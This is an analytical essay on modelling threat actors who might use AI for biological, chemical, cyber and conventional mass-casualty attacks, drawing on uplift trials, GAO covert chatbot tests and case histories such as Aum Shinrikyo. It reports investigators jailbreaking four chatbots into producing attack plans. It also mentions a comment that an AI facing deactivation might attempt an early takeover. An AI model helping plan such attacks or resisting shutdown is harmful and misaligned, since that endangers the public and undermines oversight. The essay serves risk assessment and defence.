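For example, suppose, with made-up numbers, that a state has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a mass-casualty attack in a given year and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. The yearly risk from the state is then about 1 in 11,000. If the cell is certain to try and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, it is the greater risk, although it is far less capable. An AI model that raises the cell's chance of success to 1 in 100 increases the yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points. A model that makes the state certain to succeed if it tries increases the risk by only 0.001 percentage points.

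The calculation treats intent as fixed, but a group that has never considered a biological attack might start to want one if an AI model made it look achievable. Analysts should therefore reassess an actor's intent when a model greatly increases that actor's capacity.

### When the model supplies the skill

These tiers describe what people can do, and AI models can now do some of it for them. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical participants, some with a background in cybersecurity, had eight hours to attempt a set of hacking exercises with the best chatbots of August 2025. They almost never solved the harder ones, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

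In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running two models publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved every exercise in less than an hour. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and all the exercises together cost less than $20. In Zhang's terms, tasks that people with some training had failed now required only the lowest tiers of knowledge, money and time.

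These results don't show that a novice can now do everything a professional can, because the exercises used passive systems, with nobody watching for an intruder or trying to stop one. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, and note that AI may be helping defenders too. Experience may matter more against a hospital whose staff notice the attack and respond. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a gang needs an expert to do expert-level work.

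The knowledge tiers still have a use, because Zhang defines prior domain knowledge as what the actor has without AI. That makes the tier a baseline from which to measure uplift, and the baseline stays meaningful however good the models become. It just stops being a good prediction of what the actor can do. A sensible remedy is to fill in the profile twice, once without the model and once with it, and look at which tiers change. (If an agent pursues a harmful goal without human direction, it needs a profile of its own.)

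RAND's scale handles this fairly well because it defines an OC3 operation as one "comparable to" the work of ten experienced professionals. If one person's agents can do that work, that person is running an OC3 operation. The list of examples would go out of date, however, since OC3 would no longer consist mainly of syndicates and insiders. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. That would mean more attempts at each level, but RAND's feasibility scores give only the chance that a single operation succeeds. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 operations is fairly safe against five attempts but will probably fail at least once against 500.

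Money may come to distinguish threat actors more than knowledge does. Zhang cites research by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had a larger budget for computation. If this continues to hold, attackers will be able to buy skill they used to have to learn. For easy targets, even money may not matter much, as the $20 bill suggests.

The human tiers should remain informative for longer in biology and chemistry, where people still have to do the physical work. Part of that work takes tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. The actor also needs a place to work and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell. A better chatbot might raise the extremist cell's understanding of the science by a tier or two without improving its infrastructure.

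## Why model each kind of actor separately?

The case for a separate threat model for each kind of actor has three premises:

1. Actors differ in how many there are, what they want, what they can already do, and whether fear of punishment restrains them.
2. The same AI model therefore adds a different amount of risk through each kind of actor.
3. Different safeguards stop different actors.

If these claims are right, a developer who imagines a single "malicious user" will probably misjudge both the size of the risk and how best to reduce it.

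*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a paper on biological catastrophes, includes a pooled estimate, which it labels naive. The estimate assumes one biological attack a year and a single curve for the number of deaths, on which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about three times less likely. On these assumptions, an attack has a chance of about 0.000014 of killing more than five billion people. Such a figure may help a government decide how much to spend on biosecurity. But the estimate has no term for the effect of an AI model, so if a chatbot made amateurs ten times as likely to succeed, an analyst wouldn't know which number to change.

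### The three premises

Even actors of the same kind can differ greatly. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) divides lone attackers who might try to start an epidemic into about 150,000 people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, about 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and about 200 million others. He gives each group its own figures for skill, rate of attempts and chance of being stopped. He assumes that a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as someone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering.

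The second premise holds because uplift depends on what the actor can already do. In Irregular's *Threat Models*, a matrix for cyberattacks, more expertise from a model could let a technical person who isn't a hacker run a whole attack, and could let a criminal organisation reach hardened targets.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, note that the same information can be dangerous if a rogue state has it but harmless if a terrorist does. The terrorist may lack the money, equipment or practical skill to use it. Only a large, state-like actor could build a nuclear weapon, even if others knew exactly how, but one person who knew of a flaw in a bank's software could exploit it.

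A company that monitors accounts may catch a novice who asks for help over several weeks, but a state could steal the model or train its own, leaving the company no account to monitor. Stronger protection against theft would hinder the state but do little about the novice. According to Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted by Zhang, the low- and medium-resourced actors who would probably gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at RAND's OC3, the level of cybercrime syndicates.

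Governments face the same choice. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that prevention priorities depend on how much risk comes from each source. It attributes most of the risk to terrorists and other non-state actors, and therefore favours DNA order screening, AI model safeguards and intelligence work over verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, which is aimed at states. Someone who attributed most of the risk to states might reasonably reverse those priorities.

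### The formula and a worked example

Expected yearly harm is the average harm per year over a very long run. An analyst multiplies three numbers for each kind of actor and adds up the results:

> Expected yearly harm = the sum, over all actors, of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The figures in the table are invented. In this example, an AI model raises each actor's chance of success and changes nothing else.

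| Actor | Attempts a year | Chance of success, without and with the model | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year, without and with the model | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 0.01% → 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 → 100 | 90 |
| Terrorist groups | 0.2 (one every five years) | 1% → 3% | 10,000 | 20 → 60 | 40 |
| States | 0.01 (one a century) | 50% → 55% | 1,000,000 | 5,000 → 5,500 | 500 |
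| Total | | | | 5,030 → 5,660 | 630 |

The model multiplies novices' chance of success by ten, by far the largest proportional gain. States' chance rises by only a tenth, but they account for 500 of the 630 added deaths. The total depends on the gain in percentage points, which is 5 for states and only 0.09 for novices. If the model raised novices' chance to 1%, they would add 990 deaths a year, more than states.

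The order also reverses if states gain less. If government scientists already know nearly everything they could learn from the model, their chance of success might rise only to 50.1%. States would then add 10 deaths a year, fewer than terrorist groups or novices. If states' chance of success rose by 0.9 percentage points, they would add as many deaths as novices.

No feasible experiment could show which side of that point a model is on. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a gain of 0.9 points would take about 48,000 attempts with the model and another 48,000 without it. The answer therefore depends on a judgement about what state programmes can already do. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) argues that AI companies are badly placed to make that judgement alone, because they lack the classified intelligence it requires.

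Pooling the three actors produces an average attacker who matches none of them. Together they make about ten attempts a year, about one in 1,300 attempts succeeds, and each success kills about 630,000 people on average. A developer might test the model with novices, find a tenfold increase in their success rate and apply it to this average attacker. They would predict about 50,000 deaths a year, nearly nine times the correct figure of 5,660. Another developer might test the model with experts and find a 10% increase. Applying that would give roughly the right total, but the developer would miss that novices had become ten times as dangerous.

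The model could also change the other terms in the formula. Righetti assumes that a model that can coach people through the laboratory work and planning would double the rate of attempts among people without a doctorate but leave it unchanged among the biologists. If the novices in the table also made twice as many attempts with the model, the expected deaths from their attacks would be 200 instead of 100.

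### The most likely attacker

One kind of actor can add the most expected harm while another is the most likely to carry out a successful attack. In the example, without the model, a state succeeds about once in 200 years, a terrorist group once in 500 and a novice once in 1,000. With the model, a novice succeeds about once in 100 years, a terrorist group once in 167 and a state once in 182. The order of frequency reverses, even though states still cause most of the expected deaths. A government would therefore worry most about novices if it wanted to prevent any attack, but about states if it wanted to minimise deaths.

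*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attacker who must complete a number of steps. Powerful actors are more likely to complete each step, but weak actors are far more numerous. The paper concludes that if a biological attack occurred, a powerful actor would probably be responsible. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 weak actors, each with a 10% chance of passing any step, and one powerful actor with a 90% chance. If all of them attempt a four-step attack, the expected number of successes is 0.1 for the weak actors combined and 0.66 for the powerful actor. For a two-step attack, it is 10 for the weak actors and 0.81 for the powerful one. An AI model that took over two of the four steps would therefore make the weak actors, rather than the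 powerful one, the main source of danger.

The steps in an attack are rarely equally difficult, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one, the bottleneck, limits an actor most. Montague (2023) summarises their paper as arguing that weak actors, as a class, pose most of the danger, but the paper's abstract supports that only for attacks with few steps.

### Deterrence

In the formula, deterrence reduces the number of attempts. It works if actors expect to be identified and punished, and care about the punishment.

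States usually meet both conditions. They have territory, leaders and economies that other countries can attack or sanction, and they can't easily hide a large weapons programme forever. This could explain why a state with a 50% chance of success might still make only one attempt a century.

An AI model could weaken this restraint without improving a weapon. Hersman and Nelson warn that advanced AI can help people get around export controls and hide their tracks. If better concealment raised the number of state attempts in the table from one a century to two, expected deaths would rise from 5,000 to 10,000 a year. That increase is ten times the increase from states becoming better at the attack itself.

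Threats of retaliation are also much less useful against accidents. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* considers it unlikely that a state would deliberately release a catastrophic weapon, and attributes more than 80% of the risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release. Better laboratory safety and tighter control of staff would address that risk more directly.

Terrorist groups vary in how easily they can be deterred. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI models against hidden sabotage, notes that foreign terrorist organisations risk retaliation that could end their operations, while domestic ones face prosecution. Both threats deter a group only if it wants to survive. In November 2001, Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons "as deterrent", according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.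 He was reasoning like a nuclear state, but he had just ordered attacks that were bound to bring massive retaliation.

Criminals want to survive and be paid, so defenders can discourage them by making an attack unprofitable as well as by threatening arrest. *AI Integrity* doesn't count cybercriminals among its top threats because sabotaging a model would earn them little compared with stealing it or using ordinary ransomware. An extortion gang has little to gain from attacking a hospital that can restore its data without paying, though the hospital may still be a good target for someone who wants patients to die.

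Many lone attackers cannot be deterred. Some, such as Omar Mateen, who died during his attack on a Florida nightclub in 2016, don't expect to survive. Others expect to escape identification, which Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", managed for 17 years. A lone attacker also has no territory or organisation to retaliate against. Prevention therefore depends more on noticing preparations and restricting access to the means of attack.

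Threats of punishment may not deter an AI agent. It can't be imprisoned, and it may not treat deletion as a loss. If it does, the threat could backfire. A comment under the same forum post argues that an AI which could be deactivated within a year might try to take over early, even with a relatively low chance of success. Governments can still punish the company that deploys an agent, which gives the company a reason to control it.

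### Objections to separation

One objection is that a table of guesses looks more scientific than it is. Righetti recounts that experts have long debated whether to put numbers on terrorism at all, and that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions from similar models. The top of his own 90% range for the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic is 70 times the bottom. Separating actors also requires more guesses, nine for three actors instead of three for a single malicious user.

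An analyst who pools the actors still makes assumptions about each of them, but doesn't write them down. Separate rows let critics see which assumption the result depends on, such as whether states gain more or less than 0.9 percentage points. The totals deserve little trust, and sometimes the analyst should conclude that nobody knows which actor ranks first. The literature that Righetti reviews recommends keeping such models simple, explaining them in words and drawing on a range of expert opinion.

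Actors can also change category, as when a lone extremist joins a terrorist group or a gang starts working for a government. The formula still works if analysts define the categories clearly and count each attempt once, under whoever carries it out. Righetti, for instance, counts up to five people as a lone attacker if no state or terrorist organisation directs them, even if they share its ideology. If an actor's category is unclear, analysts can use a profile of its capacities instead, and update the profile when those capacities change. Expected harms still add up correctly when actors influence each other if each actor's row includes the help it receives from the others. Mixed cases, such as a gang with a state sponsor, need more work.

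The worry about actors who aren't on the list is harder to answer. CTC Sentinel (2026), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, suggests that opposition to the rapid spread of AI may be producing attackers who don't fit familiar ideological or organisational categories. Researchers on AI and terrorism have written very little about them. Analysts can also neglect actors they already know about. Hersman and Nelson complain that AI safety work focuses too much on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little on threats from states and terrorist groups. They add that the steps for making a chemical weapon such as sarin are quite different from those for making a virus, so tests for one are a poor substitute for tests for the other.

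Replacing the list of actors with a single "malicious user" wouldn't stop evaluators from overlooking some actors, because they have to recruit particular people for their tests, and those people then stand in for every malicious user. With a list, readers can at least see which of the listed actors haven't been assessed. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves more room for AI to make a difference. He also says that anthrax and state programmes need separate analysis. A row for "other actors" would help, provided that analysts revisit it regularly, but they can't design a test for an actor they haven't thought of.

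Building safeguards for the strongest attacker, and assuming that they will stop everyone else, is a sensible way to protect a model from theft. RAND's security levels are cumulative, so a company that can keep out a leading state can probably keep out a gang.

Planning only for the strongest attacker works much less well for misuse, because that attacker may not need the help that makes a weaker one dangerous. Lewis and colleagues explain that if the only bad actors are a few highly skilled ones, scientists can publish information about a danger that is easy to discover, since those actors probably know about it already. If there are many unskilled bad actors, the same information may help them with a step they couldn't manage alone. A developer who planned only for the strongest attacker might therefore let a model explain something that it should withhold from novices.

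A developer can also make the opposite mistake of being too cautious. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that refused to release any model until it could rule out such help might have to withhold its best models from everyone. States with their own models would lose little, while ordinary users, including people working on defences, could lose a great deal.

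## What could a lone person or small cell do with AI help?

The standard threat actor in AI biosecurity is a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. By May 2025, six large developers had written thresholds for roughly this kind of actor, and Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold also has roughly this focus. Several companies also worried about more skilled actors, but the Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on measuring how much AI helps low-skilled actors.

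Novices became the standard case partly because there are so many of them, about 130 for every laboratory biologist with a doctorate on Righetti's figures. Those who work alone are also hard to detect, because they have no accomplices who might talk and no messages for the police to intercept. Lack of skill seems to hold most novices back, and a chatbot might supply that skill. It can't supply a laboratory or dangerous materials, so the Forum warns that information alone may not be enough.

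Convenience probably also played a part. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published reflections by someone who helped run the largest laboratory trial with novices. He points out that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure.

### The lone expert

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent much of his career on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

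If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of practice, proper equipment, a stock of the bacterium and a good reason to be in the laboratory, all of which a novice lacks. A chatbot that explained the basics would have barely improved his chance of success, and a company that monitored for beginners' questions would not have noticed him. Vetting staff and tracking dangerous stocks are better defences against such a person.

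Better identification of attackers might also deter a lone actor. In a paper summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Biothreats & Biosecurity*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judges that investigators can trace biological attacks better than in 2001 but are still not fully ready for the next one. The Commission adds that AI could help investigators, but could also help to design biological agents that existing methods fail to trace.

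A lone expert could still gain from AI in ways that a novice wouldn't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in adjacent fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, so a specialist in one kind of organism might manage work on another. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents able to run biological design software open it to people who couldn't use it before, and let experts try far more designs than they could by hand. The second effect could matter more for the worst outcomes, because an expert can better judge which designs are worth pursuing. But the evidence is thin, and a METR author wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now.

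### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on novices comes from Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its eight-week randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Earlier laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants, or were short. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

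The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use such models. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off.

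Participants then worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to use it or told them which materials they needed. The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

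| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the main test could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells across the whole sample could be too, though it only narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result in the last row meets that threshold, but it covers 128 people instead of 153 and is one of many comparisons, so it deserves less weight.

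A result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence here because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the much lower rates observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with it.

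Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely gives a modest benefit, though it may give none, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely for these models and users. People with AI also got further when they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group had got that far, and the AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

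The success rate without AI may matter as much as the comparison with the group that had AI. Five people with almost no experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks using search engines and videos, so inexperience was a serious obstacle but did not make success impossible. According to METR's author, people had disagreed strongly about this baseline, and the trial led several of them to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

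### A study on computers found a larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology work that needs only a computer. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave participants difficult questions and coding tasks from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use several leading AI models, and others could use only the internet.

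The study's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large gain, but novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

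Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted. On a test of practical virology, for example, they scored 28% and the experts 22%. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A few unusually good or bad participants could also have skewed the results, because ten people without a science background answered questions from several sets over two months, while most of the other 47 did a single coding task.

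The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models' full capabilities. An attacker who learned to use AI well, or trusted it more, could therefore do better than these volunteers.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence that the safeguards failed than it sounds, because participants who never mentioned a refusal may have asked questions that the safeguards were never meant to block.

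### Why the two studies differ

In a written test, a novice can copy down a model's correct answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the answer, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, so the model receives all the relevant facts in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to work out which facts are relevant.

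The behaviour of Hong's participants fits this explanation. Those who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Two in five never showed a model a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a movement from a video than from a paragraph.

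The alternatives to AI also differed in quality. In the computer study, novices found only about 5% of the answers through internet searches, which left AI plenty of room to help. In the laboratory, more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells. On one long virology task in the computer study, however, all participants received the key scientific paper, and those with AI scored slightly lower than those without, 53% against 58%. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable, but it suggests that much of AI's help lay in finding the right source. A novice who already has a good protocol may therefore gain less.

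A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the conversations and notebooks from Hong's trial with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They looked at the DNA task, which starts with choosing components, a step that a person can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

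According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part is 41%, about twice the rate for all 56. That could overstate how well the others would have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, a large share of the people who failed had used the wrong components or method.

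Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. In November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future one, and no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models. It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Developers released four new frontier models during the earlier trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR's author would like to see a trial every six months.

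### How much does tacit knowledge protect us?

The best-known case for tacit knowledge as a barrier is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of other programmes. Many programmes had money, staff and documents but achieved much less than their leaders expected. She argues that living organisms are unpredictable, so success depends on know-how that people build up together and pass on by working side by side. Secrecy makes this harder because it separates people who need to learn from each other. On this view, a lone novice with a chatbot has plenty of text but still lacks that know-how.

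Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued the opposite in 2025, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They think safety assessments overrate tacit knowledge, since much of what experts know can be put into words. One of their examples is the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who taught himself to make the explosives he used in his 2011 attacks. They also report that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. But their evidence on the models concerns only the accuracy of the guidance, and Hong's trial shows that novices can fall far short even when help is available. The Breivik case is also an imperfect guide to biology, because biological agents, unlike chemicals, can die or mutate when mishandled.

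The two sides are partly talking about different skills. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, writing with other SecureBio scientists, arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

- Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one.
- Running a whole protocol, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months.
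- Adapting a protocol to new conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

They accept that the skills that take longest to learn are a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't need them. As evidence that many people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international competition in engineering organisms each year. However, most of those people had teachers, which an attacker working in secret would lack.

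Hong's trial partly supports both views. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and skill in recognising healthy cells, yet most novices managed it, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only 9 of the 153 completed all three core tasks, even with a working laboratory and unlimited attempts, which is closer to what Ouagrham-Gormley would predict. Her evidence, though, comes mostly from programmes that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which is much harder than making a small amount of a known organism. Tacit knowledge probably still protects fairly well against an ambitious weapon but less well against a crude one, and better models will probably weaken the protection against the crude one first.

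Companies test models on tacit knowledge with written questions, which can only cover the part that somebody has written down. The tests still show how widely that part has become available. Zhang reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

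### From volunteers to attackers

The laboratory trial was in some ways easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the building, equipment and materials, so nobody had to raise money, deceive a supplier or hide from neighbours. The tasks were separate exercises, some of them simplified, so even the people who passed all of them had not carried out a complete project. The trial also did not include spreading a pathogen, which an attacker would have to do.

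Other features of the experiment made the task harder. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home. In Anthropic's 2025 threshold, the attacker has up to a year. The volunteers worked for hourly pay and a bonus, while someone obsessed with a plan might persist for much longer. But obsessed people can also be erratic and careless, and no experiment can recruit them to test how they would perform. Nobody knows whether the features that made the task harder outweigh those that made it easier.

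The trial also provides little evidence about small cells, because every participant worked alone. As an invented example, suppose a person has an independent 30% chance of succeeding at each of three tasks. One person would complete all three about 3% of the time. In a cell of three, where only one member needs to succeed at each task, the chance per task rises to 66% and the chance of completing all three to 28%. The gain would be smaller in a real cell, because members would share some gaps in knowledge. Each added member might also talk, attract attention or lose heart.

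Even if AI help has a large effect in the laboratory, it might increase the danger by less, because an attacker has other obstacles to overcome. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. This estimate is their judgement, and it covers any outbreak that people cause, not only attacks by novices.

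### Conventional attacks

Lone attackers and small cells have usually chosen guns, knives, vehicles and explosives, and AI can add much less to attacks with these weapons. Timothy McVeigh and a few helpers killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 with a home-made bomb. For such attacks, an analyst has to ask whether AI makes planning so much easier or faster that more people try, or that a larger share of them succeed.

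In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Investigators gave two of the chatbots a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two a scenario about a power grid attack meant to cause economic damage. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced information that could help an attacker, and that each produced a plan in less than 12 hours. All four refused or otherwise resisted at first, but the investigators got past the safeguards every time with commonly known techniques. GAO did not disclose those techniques or which chatbot produced which plan.

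GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and expert interviews, and called them largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, physical barriers that the chatbot had overlooked and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. A careful attacker would probably find such errors by visiting the site, but the visit would take time and might draw police attention.

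The tests are good evidence that the safeguards of spring 2026 did not stop a determined user, but much weaker evidence of uplift. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience in putting the plans together. A professional investigator knows what a workable plan looks like, so an amateur with the same chatbot might have produced a worse one. GAO accepted that it had run too few trials to draw statistical conclusions or rank the four companies.

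OpenAI has since put the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI says the model refused more often and offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company has verified this. As a further safeguard, one company suspended a GAO investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

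## Would terrorist groups use AI for mass-casualty attacks?

Some terrorist groups already use AI to plan conventional attacks and build bombs. It is much less certain that AI would enable them to make a weapon that could kill thousands, because the groups that have tried faced obstacles that advice alone can't remove.

A group usually has more money than a lone attacker, and its members can divide the work. It can also try again after a failure. Suppose each attempt to make a weapon has a 10% chance of success (an invented figure). A lone attacker who gets one attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, while a group that makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

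But every extra member might talk or turn out to be an informer. If each failed attempt also carries a 20% risk that the police end the programme, the group's chance of success falls to about 34%. AI could help the group without improving the science. If a model replaced several specialists, fewer people would know the secret, and halving that risk would raise the chance of success to about 46%.

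A group can also lose support by carrying out a mass killing. An insurgency that needs recruits, money and shelter from local people has to consider how they would react to a chemical or biological attack. A sect that expects the end of the world has less reason to worry about public reaction.

### What held Aum Shinrikyo back

In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, including trained scientists. Its legal status as a religious body made the police slow to investigate it. The sect first tried to make biological weapons. Its members released what they believed to be botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. The anthrax was a vaccine strain that was almost harmless to people.

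The chemical programme got further. Aum made sarin on a small scale and used it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed about 20 people and injured thousands. But a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne leaked and never worked as planned. The sect made the sarin for the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and the batch was impure.

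*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that groups like Aum Shinrikyo could cause far more devastation with AI assistance. It seems that AI could have helped Aum overcome some of its bottlenecks, but probably not others.

| Bottleneck | What happened to Aum | How much AI might ease it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a dangerous organism | It had a nearly harmless strain | Little, if the group has to obtain it from someone else |
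| Understanding failures | It repeated attacks that had no effect | Probably a lot |
| Producing a large quantity | Its sarin plant leaked and broke down | Somewhat, but people still have to build and run the plant |
| Spreading the agent | It used crude methods | Somewhat, in planning |
| Staying hidden | Fear of a raid forced it to hurry | Somewhat, if it needs fewer people |

Aum had graduates, premises and several years in which to keep trying after failures, so better diagnosis of those failures might have helped it more than it would help a lone novice. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that AI able to troubleshoot failed experiments could help non-state actors acquire biological agents faster. The laboratory trial with novices is a poor guide to how much such AI could help a group with Aum's resources.

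However, some of Aum's problems came from the way it was run. It gave scientific jobs to loyal insiders, and people who answered to a leader with supposedly divine powers had good reasons not to report that a project had failed. A scientist could learn from a chatbot that his product was worthless, but he might still not report it.

Al-Qaeda had less success. It began chemical and biological work in Afghanistan in the 1990s with only a few trained people, and it lost the territory where it did that work in the American-led invasion of 2001. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* notes that terrorists produced only crude, low-lethality chemical and biological weapons in the years after the September 11 attacks, but predicts that AI and synthetic biology will let well-educated terrorists create pathogens. It argues that the danger should be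 taken more seriously this time because the warnings come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. That is weak evidence, since people who build AI models may know little about how terrorist groups work.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

No terrorist has yet carried out a radiological or nuclear attack, according to *Overlooking the obvious*, a Breaking Defense opinion article by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs. Making either takes an industrial programme that only states have managed, so a terrorist group would have to steal the material or get it from someone who already had it.

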